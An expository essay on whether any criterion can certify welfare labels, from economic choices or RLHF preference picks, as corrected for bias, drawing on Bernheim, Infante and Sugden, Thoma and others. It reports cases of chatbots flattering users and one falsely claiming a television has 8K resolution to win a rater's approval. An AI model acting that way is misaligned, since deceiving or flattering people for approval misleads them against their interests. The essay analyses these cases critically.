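# Whether any criterion can certify a welfare label as corrected for bias

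## What a bias-corrected welfare label is and what it would take to certify one

A welfare label is a recorded judgment that one option is better for a particular person than another. Economists use these labels to evaluate policies, and AI developers use them to train chatbots. Both know that the judgments are often poor, because people forget facts, misread product descriptions, choose differently when hungry and give high marks to chatbots that flatter them. Economists and developers have therefore tried to correct the labels by giving people more information, waiting to see the consequences, consulting experts or asking people to reconsider. A bias-corrected label is one collected or adjusted to remove the effect of some error in the original judgment.

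To certify a corrected label is to give sufficient reason to believe that it matches the person's interests. Finding out whether it does is much harder than seeing that it differs from the original label, because there is no record of what was really better for the person that we could check the label against.

### Choices as evidence of welfare

Economists have traditionally taken their welfare labels from people's choices. In a 2016 article, the economist Douglas Bernheim used the example of a policy that will lead a woman, Norma, to eat a salad instead of a sandwich. He noted that some would call whether she is better off a matter of opinion. Economists instead ask whether Norma would choose the salad over the sandwich, which they can investigate. If she would, they record the salad as better for her. Bernheim listed the premises that justify this substitution: each person is the best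 judge of her own well-being, coherent and stable preferences govern her judgments, and those preferences guide her choices because she seeks to benefit herself when she chooses.

These premises are hard to maintain when choices vary with circumstances that seem irrelevant. Bernheim and Taubinsky (2018), in *Behavioral Public Economics*, describe a man, Norman, who has to order his lunch a week ahead. He may pick a salad if he decides at 1 p.m., just after eating, and a sandwich if he decides at 4 p.m., when he is hungry. Next week's lunch is the same in both cases, so the hour of ordering looks like a frame, which is a feature of a choice's presentation that may change what a person chooses but that the analyst assumes doesn't affect the person's welfare. That assumption is wrong if Norman cares about when he orders as well as what he eats. The hour is then part of what he is choosing, so,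 as Bernheim and Taubinsky point out, there is no frame and arguably no bias.

A choice is biased when it is guided by something other than the chooser's welfare and goes against that welfare as a result. In Bernheim and Taubinsky's notation, U(x, f) is a function that accounts for a person's choices of x in frame f, and V(x) is the person's welfare from x, which does not depend on the frame. A frame produces bias wherever U and V rank the options differently. Norman's 4 p.m. order is biased if the sandwich has the higher U at that hour but the salad has the higher V. His choices reveal U in each frame but not V, so the conflict between his two orders doesn't show which one was biased, if either was.

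An analyst who wants to keep using choices as evidence of welfare must decide which ones to trust. A criterion is a test that sorts judgments into those to trust and those to set aside. The choices that the analyst keeps as good evidence of welfare form the welfare-relevant domain. One possible criterion is to ignore what people order when they are hungry, though someone would have to defend it. Bernheim prefers to look for characterization failure, his term for a choice that rests on a misunderstanding of the options or their outcomes, given the information the person had.

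### Picks between two replies

AI developers gather labels through reinforcement learning from human feedback. A rater reads a prompt and two replies and marks the better reply. The developer then fits a reward model, a program that gives each reply to a prompt a numerical score, so that the marked replies tend to score above the rejected ones. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, puts the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B at 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))), where r is the score. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of one point gives about 73 percent, and a lead of two points gives about 88 percent. The developer looks for the scores that make the recorded picks most probable. Economists know the same formula as the binary logit model of consumer choice, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes. Only differences between scores affect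 the probabilities, so adding ten points to every reply's score would change nothing. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, describes a reward model as a proxy and not an absolute measuring device. Finally, the developer trains the chatbot to write replies that the reward model scores highly, using the fitted scores as what *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls a "surrogate objective".

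This procedure does not distinguish sound picks from mistaken ones. A rater may reward confidence in a false answer, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns, and the fitted model will then give confidence a higher score. Raters also interpret the question differently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) observes that one rater may read "helpful" as informative, another as emotionally supportive and another as actionable. The paper finds that the method assumes that each rater has a preference about the reply, that the task captures this preference, and that pooling the picks recovers the true signal when raters disagree. A developer who reads the picks as welfare labels must also assume that the reply a rater prefers is the better one for the user.

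Some developers want to read labels as records of users' welfare, or at least want their systems to serve that welfare. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company's chatbot Claude should behave, distinguishes helpfulness from "pleasing the user" and says Claude should give weight to the user's long-term flourishing. There is good evidence that pleasing users can differ from serving them. Participants in the experiments of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) rated the replies of a sycophantic system, one that flatters users and agrees with them, about 9 percent higher in quality than those of a non-sycophantic system. *SpecEval* (2025) cites an example from a released product, an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively sycophantic.

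Developers commonly use two remedies for bias. They can replace the user's verdict with that of an informed rater, who has facts, expertise or time that the user lacked. They can also collect a hindsight label, which a judge gives after seeing the real or simulated outcome. An informed rater may still lack hindsight, and a judge with hindsight has usually seen the outcome of only one of the two options.

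### A television and a novel

A shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and a chatbot falsely says that a certain set has it. The shopper initially prefers this reply to an honest one saying that no set in the shop has 8K, but reverses the label after learning the truth.

The case comes from *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which compared immediate ratings with ratings given in hindsight. In one exchange, a model trained on immediate ratings claimed 8K resolution for two televisions that lacked it. The paper also scored the shopper's outcome separately from anyone's satisfaction. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a television that failed the shopper's requirement scored −1. Buying one that met it scored the price of the cheapest qualifying television divided by the price paid, so a shopper who paid $2,500 when $2,000 would have sufficed scored 0.8. Liang and colleagues could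 compute this score, which they called "true utility", because they had written the requirement themselves and had the full table of each television's features.

Now suppose Ana has finished her first novel and shows it to a chatbot. Reply E praises its fresh voice and encourages her to send the book out. Reply F lists its faults, including a slow opening and a plot that stalls halfway. Ana reads both and prefers E, but after looking into how often the book trade turns writers away, she prefers F. She might have come across The Millions' *A Right Fit*, an article on literary agents, which puts the odds that one agent would take on a writer without connections at roughly 1 in 11,111 and describes another agent rejecting 18 of 19 query letters in 14 minutes.

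If Ana followed E, then a year later she has sent the book out, collected refusals, made friends with other unpublished writers and is halfway through a second novel. If she followed F, she has spent months on revision, discovered that she likes editing more than writing, and taken a job at a small press. Either way, she is glad of the reply she followed. Each reply has helped to form the person who later approves of it, and the two Anas would give opposite hindsight labels. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, examined the general pattern, in which someone infers what she should do now from the gladness she expects to feel later.

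Ana is invented, but her first reaction is common. In one study in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging system, then chose the one they would most want to keep talking to. Of these people, 54.6 percent chose the sycophantic system. They tended to say that it understood them best, while people who chose the challenging system were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. The groups did not differ detectably in how often they cited the most useful advice as their reason. They seem to have wanted different things from a conversation, which does not mean that either group had its facts wrong.

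### Three things that "corrected" can mean

A claim that a label is bias-corrected may mean only that the label moved in the expected direction. Suppose a developer suspects that writers overrate praise, gives Ana the facts about rejection, and sees her switch from E to F. The developer predicted this switch, but it could have happened for bad reasons. The figure of 1 in 11,111 concerns a single agent in a single year, and Writer Beware's *Assertions and Statistics* cautions that reliable averages for rejection rates do not exist, so Ana may have gone from too much hope to too little. A large shift doesn't prove that a label was corrected any more than a small one does. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from a set of harm judgments, the majority verdict flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts, but they left open whether such filtering leads to better reward models.

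A stronger claim is that the corrected label agrees with other measures. OpenAI (2025) says in its Model Spec, a public statement of how its models should behave, that an assistant asked to critique a user's work should give constructive feedback and act as a "firm sounding board". A rater who applied that rule would probably choose F, as Ana did, and an experienced editor might too. But measures of how well Ana felt understood or how eager she was to keep writing would support E. Agreement can also come from a shared error. Raters who all take "helpful" to mean "informative" will agree with one another, and each will agree with her own earlier ratings, even where the user needed something else. Ghafouri and colleagues similarly point out that consistency checks cannot detect a rater who reliably applies an unintended reading of the question.

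Even a clear improvement in the writing would settle Ana's case only for someone who had already decided that her interests amount to having a better manuscript. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) measured improvement on short writing tasks, in which participants revised drafts after feedback from systems with different manners. Average quality rose in every group, by 0.239 points on a five-point scale with the most sycophantic system and by 0.337 with the objective one. After adjusting for the task and the quality of the first drafts, the study found no significant difference in the final texts. A novel is much longer, so the result may not carry over.

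Certification requires the third and strongest claim, that the label matches the person's interests. Assessing it requires a theory of interests, which is a substantive claim about what makes a person's life go better. Bernheim and Taubinsky group the main theories into three families. Hedonists hold that well-being consists in pleasure and the absence of pain. Preference theorists hold that it consists in having one's preferences satisfied, whether or not one knows it. Objective theorists hold that certain goods are worth having whether or not one wants them. All three would need more than the labels to judge Ana's case. A hedonist would compare the pleasures and pains of her two possible lives. A preference theorist would have to say which of her preferences count: those she had before she read about agents, those she had afterwards, or those of one of the two later Anas. An objective theorist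 might weigh the finished second novel against the skill and steady work at the press.

The television case looks certifiable because the goal is fixed in advance and the chatbot's reply does not alter it. Bernheim distinguishes direct judgments, about outcomes that people care about for their own sake, from indirect judgments, about the means to those outcomes. If we take the shopper's need for 8K as given, the preference for one reply over the other is an indirect judgment based on a factual error, which anyone with the specification sheet can show. Hedonists, preference theorists and objective theorists can all accept the corrected label, provided that they accept the requirement as a fair statement of what the shopper has at stake. Liang and colleagues built that condition into their study by giving participants their requirements along with their instructions. The condition could fail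 in an actual store, where a shopper might insist on 8K and turn out not to care about it.

Ana's case has no such requirement. She may want to publish, to write well, to enjoy her evenings or to avoid humiliation, and the facts about agents matter to these aims in different ways. If she preferred E because she thought publication was likely, then learning the odds corrected a factual mistake. If she preferred E because she wanted the courage to continue, the same facts may have changed how much weight she gives to publication without correcting anything. Her switch to F looks the same either way. A developer training a reward model on her conversation would still have to mark one of the two replies as better, and the fitting procedure would treat that mark the same way as the one for the shopper.

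## The circle between mistakes and true preferences

The television shopper's label was easy to correct because the experimenters had written down what the shopper needed. Analysts seldom have such a record, so they have to infer what people want from their judgments, including those the analysts suspect are mistaken.

An experiment with coffee mugs shows why this is difficult. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe how Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler randomly divided students into groups. Some students, the choosers, said whether they would rather have a mug or each of a range of sums of money. Others, the sellers, were given a mug and said whether they would sell it for each of the same sums. Both groups faced the same choice of what to take home, but the median value of the mug was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among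 the sellers. Infante and colleagues think it would be very hard to justify a twofold difference on the grounds that one group already had the mug. But the figures don't show whether the sellers overvalued the mug or the choosers undervalued it.

### The argument step by step

Suppose an economist wants to correct these valuations and accepts four premises:

1. Correcting a label means removing the effect of a mistake.
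2. A judgment is mistaken if it departs from what the person truly prefers.
3. The only evidence of what a person truly prefers is the person's own judgments.
4. Only judgments that are free of mistakes are good evidence of what the person truly prefers.

The economist then can't find the mistaken valuations without first knowing the students' true preferences, and can't know the true preferences without first finding the mistaken valuations. Bernheim warns that economists can easily fall into this circle, because most studies implicitly define a mistaken choice as one that goes against true preferences. The argument shows that someone who accepts all four premises has no way to identify mistakes, even if people make them.

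Each premise is open to challenge. An analyst might say that correction only tidies the data to fit a model and has nothing to do with mistakes. Beck (2022) recounts in *The Econ within or the Econ above?* that Infante and colleagues raised this possibility by comparing correction with a model of unemployment that gives every job seeker one location. Some real job seekers have two homes or none, so the economist has to assign them a single location. Recording the mug as worth $5 to everyone would be the same kind of tidying. Beck objects that preferences adjusted to suit a planner's model are poor evidence of anyone's welfare.

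Bernheim instead defines a mistake by the person's misunderstanding of the options, rather than by a departure from true preferences. Others deny that judgments are the only evidence. In some energy markets, competing suppliers sell an identical product under complicated tariffs, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest. Infante and colleagues accept that these choices are mistakes, because anyone can rank the tariffs by price without asking the customers how they see them. They find no comparable ranking for mugs, or for apples and chocolate bars. Reports of happiness don't supply one, because they are judgments too, and people give more weight to whichever part of their lives they are thinking about.

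A theory of interests could supply evidence that does not come from the person's judgments. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* argues that the presumption in favor of people's choices should be open to rebuttal on welfare grounds, for example when people's chosen ends lead to an early death or serious illness and bring too little in return. An analyst who argues this way escapes the circle but must then defend a view about what makes a life go well.

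One could also argue that analysts need not remove every mistake before using the judgments that remain. Bernheim and Rangel's unambiguous choice relation lets analysts draw conclusions from conflicting choices by ranking x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available.

### The problem of the criterion

This circle is a case of what philosophers call the problem of the criterion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion* presents it as two questions, which propositions are true and how we can tell which are true. Answering either question seems to require already having an answer to the other. For labels, the questions become which labels are right and how we can tell. Roderick Chisholm held that there are only three possible responses, which the same encyclopedia's *Roderick M. Chisholm* lists as particularism, methodism and skepticism.

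Particularists start from cases they are confident about and look for a rule that fits them. Bernheim does this when he begins with American visitors to Britain who look left and step in front of traffic coming from the right. He takes it as plain that they have made a mistake, then asks what makes it one. A developer could likewise collect cases such as the television falsely described as having 8K resolution, and look for a criterion that corrects all of them. The weakness is that such cases are clear largely because nobody doubts the person's goal. Success on them shows that a criterion can detect a bad means to an agreed end, but not that it can judge between the two replies to Ana, whose ends are part of what is in question.

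Methodists start from a rule and use it to sort the cases. Infante and colleagues describe a method of this kind by Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker, who consider a physician choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient's earlier answers to a survey about gambles over states of health conflict with expected utility theory, which ranks gambles by the probability-weighted average value of their outcomes. Bleichrodt and colleagues treat this theory as the right standard for choices under risk. They therefore fit the answers to a psychological model that allows for distorted probabilities and a special aversion to losses, remove both features, and use what is left to choose for the patient. This gives the physician a consistent ranking, but someone still has to show that the patient's aversion to losses was an error rather than something the patient cared about.

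A rule can also reveal a conflict between choices without showing which choice is the mistake. The Allais paradox, the best-known challenge to expected utility theory, involves two choices. The first is between $500,000 for certain and a gamble with a 10 percent chance of $2,500,000, an 89 percent chance of $500,000 and a 1 percent chance of nothing. The second is between an 11 percent chance of $500,000 and a 10 percent chance of $2,500,000. Many people take the certain $500,000 in the first and the chance of $2,500,000 in the second. Under the theory, if receiving nothing has a value of zero, the first choice implies that 0.11 times the value of $500,000 exceeds 0.10 times the value of $2,500,000, and the second implies the reverse. The statistician Leonard Savage, who had set out axioms for the theory, made both choices when he first saw the problem. He found the inconsistency intolerable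 and reconsidered, though he still felt drawn to his original answers. Changing either choice would have satisfied the axioms, so he could not use them to decide which one to change.

Skeptics doubt both the cases and the rules. A developer who agreed with them would keep collecting labels without claiming that any had been corrected. The economist Robert Sugden comes close to this position, as Thoma (2021) explains in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*. He gives up ranking options by how well they serve a person and ranks only sets of options, counting a person as better off when their set gains options and loses none. This would support showing Ana both replies, but it would not help a developer who has to mark one of them as better.

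### One model with two readings

Bernheim shows that the circle can remain even when everyone agrees on how people choose. He imagines a person who discards every option whose value of u falls below a threshold, then picks the option with the highest s from the rest. Norman takes u to be welfare and s to be salience, which is how strongly an option attracts attention, so he thinks people settle for the most noticeable option that is good enough. Norma takes s to be welfare and u to be salience, so she thinks people pick the best of the options they notice.

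Suppose the threshold is 4, option a has s = 3 and u = 5, and option b has s = 2 and u = 9. Both options have u above the threshold and a has the higher s, so the person picks a. Norman calls this a mistake, since b would have given the person 9 units of welfare instead of 5. Norma says the person chose correctly, because a gives 3 units and b only 2.

More choices would not settle the matter, because Norman and Norma make the same prediction for every set of options and every threshold. If we add option c, with s = 5 and u = 3, and keep the threshold at 4, the person discards c and still picks a. Norman thinks the person was right to reject the worst option, while Norma thinks the person overlooked the best one. If we raise the threshold to 6, only b clears it and the person picks b, which Norman regards as an improvement and Norma as a loss. Their daughter Felicity thinks the person wants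 both s and u and struggles to reconcile them. She would need to know how to weigh the two before calling the choice of a right or mistaken.

Norman and Norma could ask people how they feel. If reports of well-being rose with u and were unrelated to s, Norman would have a good case, provided Norma accepted that the reports were at least a rough guide to welfare. Bernheim expects the reports to rise with both u and s, because attractive options also tend to be noticeable. Norman and Norma would then have to argue about which reports to trust.

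Developers face the same difficulty if raters discard replies that seem inaccurate and then pick the most encouraging of the rest. One developer might see the raters' taste for encouragement as a bias and adjust the labels to favor accuracy. Another might think that, once a reply is accurate enough, encouragement is most of what a discouraged user needs, and leave the labels unchanged. They could disagree in this way even if both had the same data and an excellent model of the raters.

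### Is it a mistake to favor the present?

Economists disagree in this way about impatience. A common model, quasi-hyperbolic discounting, values a series of experiences as u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …), where u₀ is the value of the present experience and u₁, u₂ and so on are the values of experiences in later periods. The factor δ discounts the future at a steady rate, and β, when it is below 1, further reduces the weight of all later periods.

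Suppose a person with β = ½ and δ = 1 can do a task that brings 6 units of discomfort on the day and 10 units of benefit the day after. A week ahead, both lie in the future and are halved, so the task is worth −3 + 5 = 2 and the person agrees to do it. On the day, only the benefit is halved, so the task is worth −6 + 5 = −1 and the person refuses. Many economists call this refusal present bias. They measure welfare as if β were 1, which makes the task worth 4 and the refusal a mistake.

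Bernheim points out that the same model allows the opposite view. Perhaps people find happiness by living in the moment and think about the future too abstractly. The mistake would then be agreeing to the task a week ahead. He notes that many cultures encourage people to live in the moment, and that people near death are said to regret working too much. He suspects economists who favor the long view may be successful workaholics who think everyone should be more like them.

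These observations make the opposite view worth taking seriously, but they don't establish it. Bernheim rejects regret as a general test of mistakes because it arbitrarily favors people's later view of their choices, and the same objection applies to regrets at the end of life. He also agrees with doctors that addiction is a problem. There he relies on evidence about how addictive substances affect the brain, and he denies that this evidence counts against impatience in general.

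The disagreement goes beyond β. Ericson and Laibson use the broader term "present-focused preferences" for models that give priority to present experience, and treat present bias as a special case. A person can have such preferences without ever abandoning a plan or wishing to be held to one. The economist Bryan Caplan holds that any discounting of the future is irrational, so even a steady δ below 1 would be an error. Rizzo and Whitman, in *Escaping Paternalism Book Club*, call his view defensible but highly uncommon among neoclassical and behavioral economists. All sides might agree, based on a person's choices, on how much she discounts the future, but they could still disagree about how much of that discounting is a mistake.

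### What behavior leaves open

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that even perfect knowledge of a person's behavior doesn't determine what the person values. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person values, and a planner p, which turns those values into behavior and contains all the person's biases. An observer has to find a pair for which p(R) equals the person's behavior. Every R has a p that works, because a planner could produce the same behavior regardless of what the person valued. Someone who always picks a over b may value a and choose well, or value b and always choose the worst option. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. Reversing both the values and the planner in a sensible account of a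 person gives an account that is about as simple and fits equally well. Some absurd accounts, such as one on which the person values nothing and acts as they do anyway, are among the simplest. They argue, though they don't prove, that the accounts people find sensible are more complicated than these. An observer therefore needs what they call normative assumptions, about what people are likely to value or how they are likely to go wrong, and these can't be learned from behavior. Since people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share such assumptions.

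Bernheim proposes one such assumption. Suppose Norman never orders salad, and an economist says that he really prefers it but always acts from habit. If Norman would not order salad in any setting, Bernheim rejects the claim that salad is better for him by his own judgment. This sensible restriction rules out the more fanciful hidden preferences. However, it doesn't settle which of Norman and Norma's readings is right, because the person in their example chooses both options, a when the threshold is 4 and b when it is 6.

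### The rational agent inside the person

Many behavioral economists assume that people would have consistent preferences if they reasoned without error. Thaler and Sunstein, who popularized "nudging" people toward better choices, describe bad decisions as ones that people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues use the term "preference purification" for the attempt to recover these error-free preferences. They argue that it treats a human being as a rational agent who knows what they want but is trapped inside a psychological shell that interferes.

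Infante and colleagues test the idea on Joe, who is choosing between cake and fruit in a cafeteria and takes whichever is displayed more prominently. They imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but perfect information, reasoning and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If these facts don't determine which is better overall, he may still feel drawn to whichever is more prominent. They find no principle of sound reasoning that he would violate by taking it. Removing all of Joe's errors might therefore leave his choices as dependent on the display as before.

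Thoma grants that perfect rationality might lead SuperReasoner to settle on a consistent ranking and stick to it, since people with inconsistent preferences may accept a series of trades that leaves them worse off. But if he had picked the ranking arbitrarily, it would be no evidence of what is better for Joe.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman, who had defended a form of purification, replied in 2016 that purification does not require an inner agent. In Beck's account of the reply, Hausman describes a person who cares about health, knows that sugar binges are bad for it, and regrets them immediately afterwards. From this we can conclude that the person would prefer fruit to cake if fully rational, without supposing that some part of the person has already worked out the right answer.

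Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden replied in *'On the Econ within'* (2016) that Hausman had made the case look easier than it is. Their Joe cares about his health and appearance, but also about small pleasures, and he thinks there is a place in life for spontaneity as well as for resolve. He deeply regrets buying cake when he is in front of the mirror, but in the cafeteria he would regret having brought only enough money for the cheaper fruit. Hausman has to explain why the regret at the mirror shows what Joe really prefers and the regret in the cafeteria does not. Asking Joe which regret better reflects his true self may not help, because his answer may also depend on where he is when we ask.

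Infante and colleagues argued that purification assumes a capacity for error-free reasoning that would produce the same preferences in every context. They said they were not accusing economists of believing in a little person inside the head. In their view, psychologists can explain how a display affects choices by describing how it directs attention, and calling one distribution of attention correct adds nothing to the explanation.

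The critique is most persuasive when a person's aims conflict, as Joe's do. Hausman's example looks easier because he takes the person's regret and general concern for health as evidence that they care more about health and appearance than about the pleasure of sweets. Choosing the cake looks like a mistake if we accept that ranking, but Infante and colleagues dispute it.

Beck tries to define purified preferences without assuming any special process of reasoning. He says they are the preferences a person would have if their attitudes fit together and were otherwise as close as possible to their actual attitudes. Someone who intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires choosing fruit over cake, and believes that the choice is up to them should also intend to choose the fruit. If they intend to choose the cake, their attitudes clash, and a friend could point this out as well as an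 inner agent could. Changing that one intention would remove the clash.

Beck acknowledges two problems with this account. He has to explain why we can learn about a person's welfare from preferences the person doesn't have, and several equally small changes may each make the person's attitudes fit together. Joe could give up the cake, but he could also soften his intention to stay healthy into an intention to eat well most of the time. To say which change corrects a mistake, we would need to know which attitude was mistaken, which is the original circle. Beck hopes to make progress by drawing on widely shared beliefs about what is good for people. Those beliefs may support choosing the fruit, but they are themselves a modest theory of interests.

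Thoma thinks both sides have looked for the wrong thing. If purified preferences are real states of mind, then people must be acting against their own better judgment whenever their choices are inconsistent, which is implausible. If they are only the preferences people would have in better conditions, they may have little to do with what people want now. Someone who knew all publicly available information might have no desire to read, but that doesn't make reading pointless for people who know less.

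She proposes starting from people's desires about particular features of the options, such as the taste, price and healthiness of a snack. People form an overall preference from these desires when they have to choose, and they can do it badly. A preference is then mistaken if it serves those desires poorly, so we can criticize it without assuming that the person already had a better overall preference. In *Reply to Hausman* (2023), Thoma similarly argues that the states of mind that best explain choices are usually evaluations of particular aspects of the options.

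This avoids the inner rational agent, but analysts still have to find out what people desire and how much each desire matters. Thoma admits that evidence of mistakes is hard to get without talking to the person, and what the person says is another judgment that may depend on the context. She also accepts that desires may be too vague or too different in kind to determine a single ranking, in which case she would leave the options unranked. A developer who knew everything Ana wanted from her writing might still be unable to say that she was mistaken either to prefer the encouraging reply or to change her mind.

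## Factual misunderstanding as a test of mistakes

Bernheim tries to avoid the circularity by asking whether the person understood the options, and whether the person would choose differently with a correct understanding. An analyst could in principle answer both questions without already knowing the person's preferences.

### The red box and the yellow box

In Bernheim's main example, Norma must choose between two closed boxes. The red box contains apples and the yellow box contains pears. She looked inside both earlier, but now thinks the yellow box contains bananas. She prefers bananas to apples and apples to pears, so she takes the yellow box. If she looked inside again, she would take the red one.

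Norma cares about fruit, not boxes, so her choice of a box is an indirect judgment and her ranking of the fruits is a direct one. Bernheim argues that behavioral economics gives us reason to doubt some indirect judgments but no direct ones. In his view, an analyst who says that Norma likes bananas too much is only disagreeing with her about what makes a good life.

Norma's choice of the yellow box is a mistake for two reasons. It involves characterization failure, because her picture of the options conflicts with information she had, and she would choose the other box in a setting where she did not misunderstand. Neither condition is enough alone. If Norma had liked pears more than apples, her bad memory would have led her to the right box, and if she only changed her choice, she might simply want different fruit on different days. Bernheim and Taubinsky add that the misunderstanding must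 affect only one of the two conflicting choices, because if Norma were confused both times, the analyst could not use one choice to correct the other.

Bernheim and Taubinsky describe a person as trying to pick, from a set of available actions X, the action x with the highest u(g(x)), where g(x) is the action's outcome and u is the value the person puts on that outcome. For Norma, the actions are taking the red box and taking the yellow box, and g(yellow) is a box of pears. A critic of her choice could say that she was wrong about which actions were available or about their outcomes, that she failed to pick the action she valued most, or that she valued the wrong things. Characterization failure covers errors about the actions and their outcomes. Bernheim and Taubinsky refuse to overrule what people value. They also doubt that analysts can detect a failure to pick the most valued action without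 assuming that they know u. Someone who plans to eat salad and then orders pizza may have a weak will, or may value things differently at lunchtime.

The American pedestrian's choice in London also has both features. If he says afterwards that he thought it was safe to cross, he shows that he had a false picture of the outcome, and his looking only to the left supports his account. His behavior when he looks both ways shows that he would have waited if he had seen the traffic. The analyst doesn't have to assume that he wants to stay alive, because his other choices are evidence of it.

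### Finding out what someone misunderstood

Bernheim compares two things Norma might say when she opens the yellow box. She might say she wishes she had picked the red box because apples would have made her happier. This is only regret, and she may have changed her mind since choosing. Or she might say, "I forgot there were pears in this box", and add that she would have picked the red one if she had remembered. This ties her choice to a particular false belief. But people who regret a choice may find it comfortable to claim they forgot something, so it would be safer to ask Norma what the boxes contain before she chooses.

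Analysts can also study how people take in information. Voters tend to favor candidates near the top of a ballot, and Bernheim suggests using eye-tracking to check whether they read the names lower down. His evidence about addiction also concerns how people process information. A system in the brain learns which cues predict rewards, and addictive substances make it exaggerate the connection.

An analyst can sometimes remove the source of an error without correcting the person's mistaken belief. Suppose Norman bets on a fair coin and will pay less for a bet on heads after a run of heads, because he thinks tails is due. Bernheim proposes giving the two sides new names before every toss, without telling Norman which name belongs to which side. The bets are worth the same as before, but Norman can no longer connect them with past tosses, so his belief that tails is due cannot affect what he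 pays. Bernheim would trust what Norman pays for the renamed bets and set aside what he pays for the original ones.

Mistakes are easiest to identify when one option is better whatever the person's tastes. Bernheim and Taubinsky cite a study of a large American firm where most employees chose health plans that were worse than another plan on offer. The plans differed only in premiums and cost sharing. An employee who pays $600 more in premiums to reduce a deductible by $500, for example, loses money whether or not she falls ill. If she prefers more money to less, the analyst can infer that she misunderstood something without knowing what. But Bernheim and Taubinsky point out that such choices are mathematics problems with one correct answer, whereas most choices depend on what the person wants.

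### One payment described in two ways

Preferences matter again in Bernheim's financial example. Asset A is a $10 investment that grows by 6 percent a day, compounded daily, for 15 days, reaching 10 × 1.06¹⁵, or about $23.97. Asset B pays $24 in 15 days. Apart from three cents of rounding, the assets are the same, but they have no correct price because people differ in how much they mind waiting.

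Suppose Norman would pay at most $15 for A and $20 for B. As with the mugs, the difference does not show which price is mistaken. Bernheim therefore gives Norman a test on compound interest. If he fails, there is reason to think he doesn't know what A will pay, and the analyst sets aside his choices about A. His failure is no reason to doubt his choices about B, which require no knowledge of compounding. The analyst then takes $20 as the value of both assets to Norman.

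His loss depends on the price of A. He would buy it at $12 and refuse it at $22 whether or not he understood it, so he loses nothing at those prices. At $16 he refuses an asset worth $20 to him and loses $4. The loss approaches its maximum of $5 as the price falls toward $15. If all prices from $0 to $25 were equally likely, the price would fall between $15 and $20 one time in five, and his average loss in those cases would be $2.50, so his expected loss would be 50 cents. More generally, the largest possible loss is the difference between the two valuations, and the expected loss is proportional to the square of that difference when all prices are equally likely.

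### Lessons in compound interest

Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi (2021), in *Evaluating Deliberative Competence*, used pairs like A and B to test whether financial education improves people's choices. In 2014 they recruited 504 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labor market. One group watched a video lesson on compound interest based on a popular investment guide. The lesson taught the rule of 72, that an investment earning r percent per period doubles in about 72/r periods. A control group watched a video about index funds.

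For each of ten future payments, the participants then said what immediate payment they would value equally. They valued each future payment twice, once described as a plain sum and once as an investment. For example, they valued both $20 in 36 days and the proceeds of $10 invested for 36 days at 2 percent a day. The researchers did not tell them that the two were equivalent. Finally, the participants took a test that included five questions about compounding.

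The lesson looked like a success by the usual standards. People who took it answered 68 percent of the compounding questions correctly, compared with 39 percent in the control group. They also valued the investments at 73 cents per dollar of eventual payment, compared with 59 cents in the control group. The higher valuation seemed to be an improvement because most people underestimate compounding.

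However, the average gap between a person's two valuations of the same payment hardly changed. It was 24.4 cents per dollar in the control group and 22.9 cents among people who took the lesson, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance. The lesson had raised valuations indiscriminately, including those of people who already valued the investments correctly or too highly, so it helped some participants and harmed others. Group averages would have hidden this, because people who took the lesson valued the plain sums at 73 cents too and so seemed, on average, to have lost their bias. Bernheim reported this result in 2016 as a case in which better knowledge did not improve welfare.

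Two other groups in the 2014 experiment help to explain it. One watched the lesson without its exhortations and anecdotes. They answered an average of 3.2 of the five questions correctly, compared with 2.0 in the control group, but the two groups' valuations of the investments did not differ detectably. The other group saw the basic explanation of compounding and the inspirational material, including a remark attributed to Einstein that compound interest is the most powerful force in the universe, but did not learn the rule of 72. They answered only 2.5 questions correctly, yet valued the investments at 78 cents per dollar. The lesson's effect on valuations therefore came mostly from its rhetoric, although its instruction did more to improve people's knowledge.

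In 2018 Ambuehl and colleagues ran a second experiment with 401 people and added practice questions with automatic feedback. The gains in test scores and in valuations of the investments were about the same as before, but this time the average gap between a person's two valuations was also smaller after the lesson, at 18.6 cents per dollar compared with 25.7 cents in the control group. The later version in the *American Economic Review*, Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi (2022), concludes that the two lessons are equally beneficial by the usual measures, although only one reduced the average severity of people's errors.

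These comparisons can hold even if the plain-sum valuations contain some biases. The control groups valued a dollar in 36 days at only about 75 cents, perhaps because they were very impatient or doubted that the researchers would pay. Ambuehl and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, such biases change both valuations in roughly the same proportion. If people gave the future only half the weight they should, their true losses would be about twice the measured ones with either lesson, so the lesson with the smaller measured loss would still have the smaller true loss. The researchers can therefore compare lessons without deciding whether impatience is a mistake, but they would have to decide that to put a dollar figure on anyone's loss.

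### Understanding or a new mood

A person who chooses differently after a lesson on compound interest may understand it better, or may just be more excited about saving. The plain sums offer a partial check because valuing them requires no compounding. If the lesson changes how people value them, it has done more than explain compound interest.

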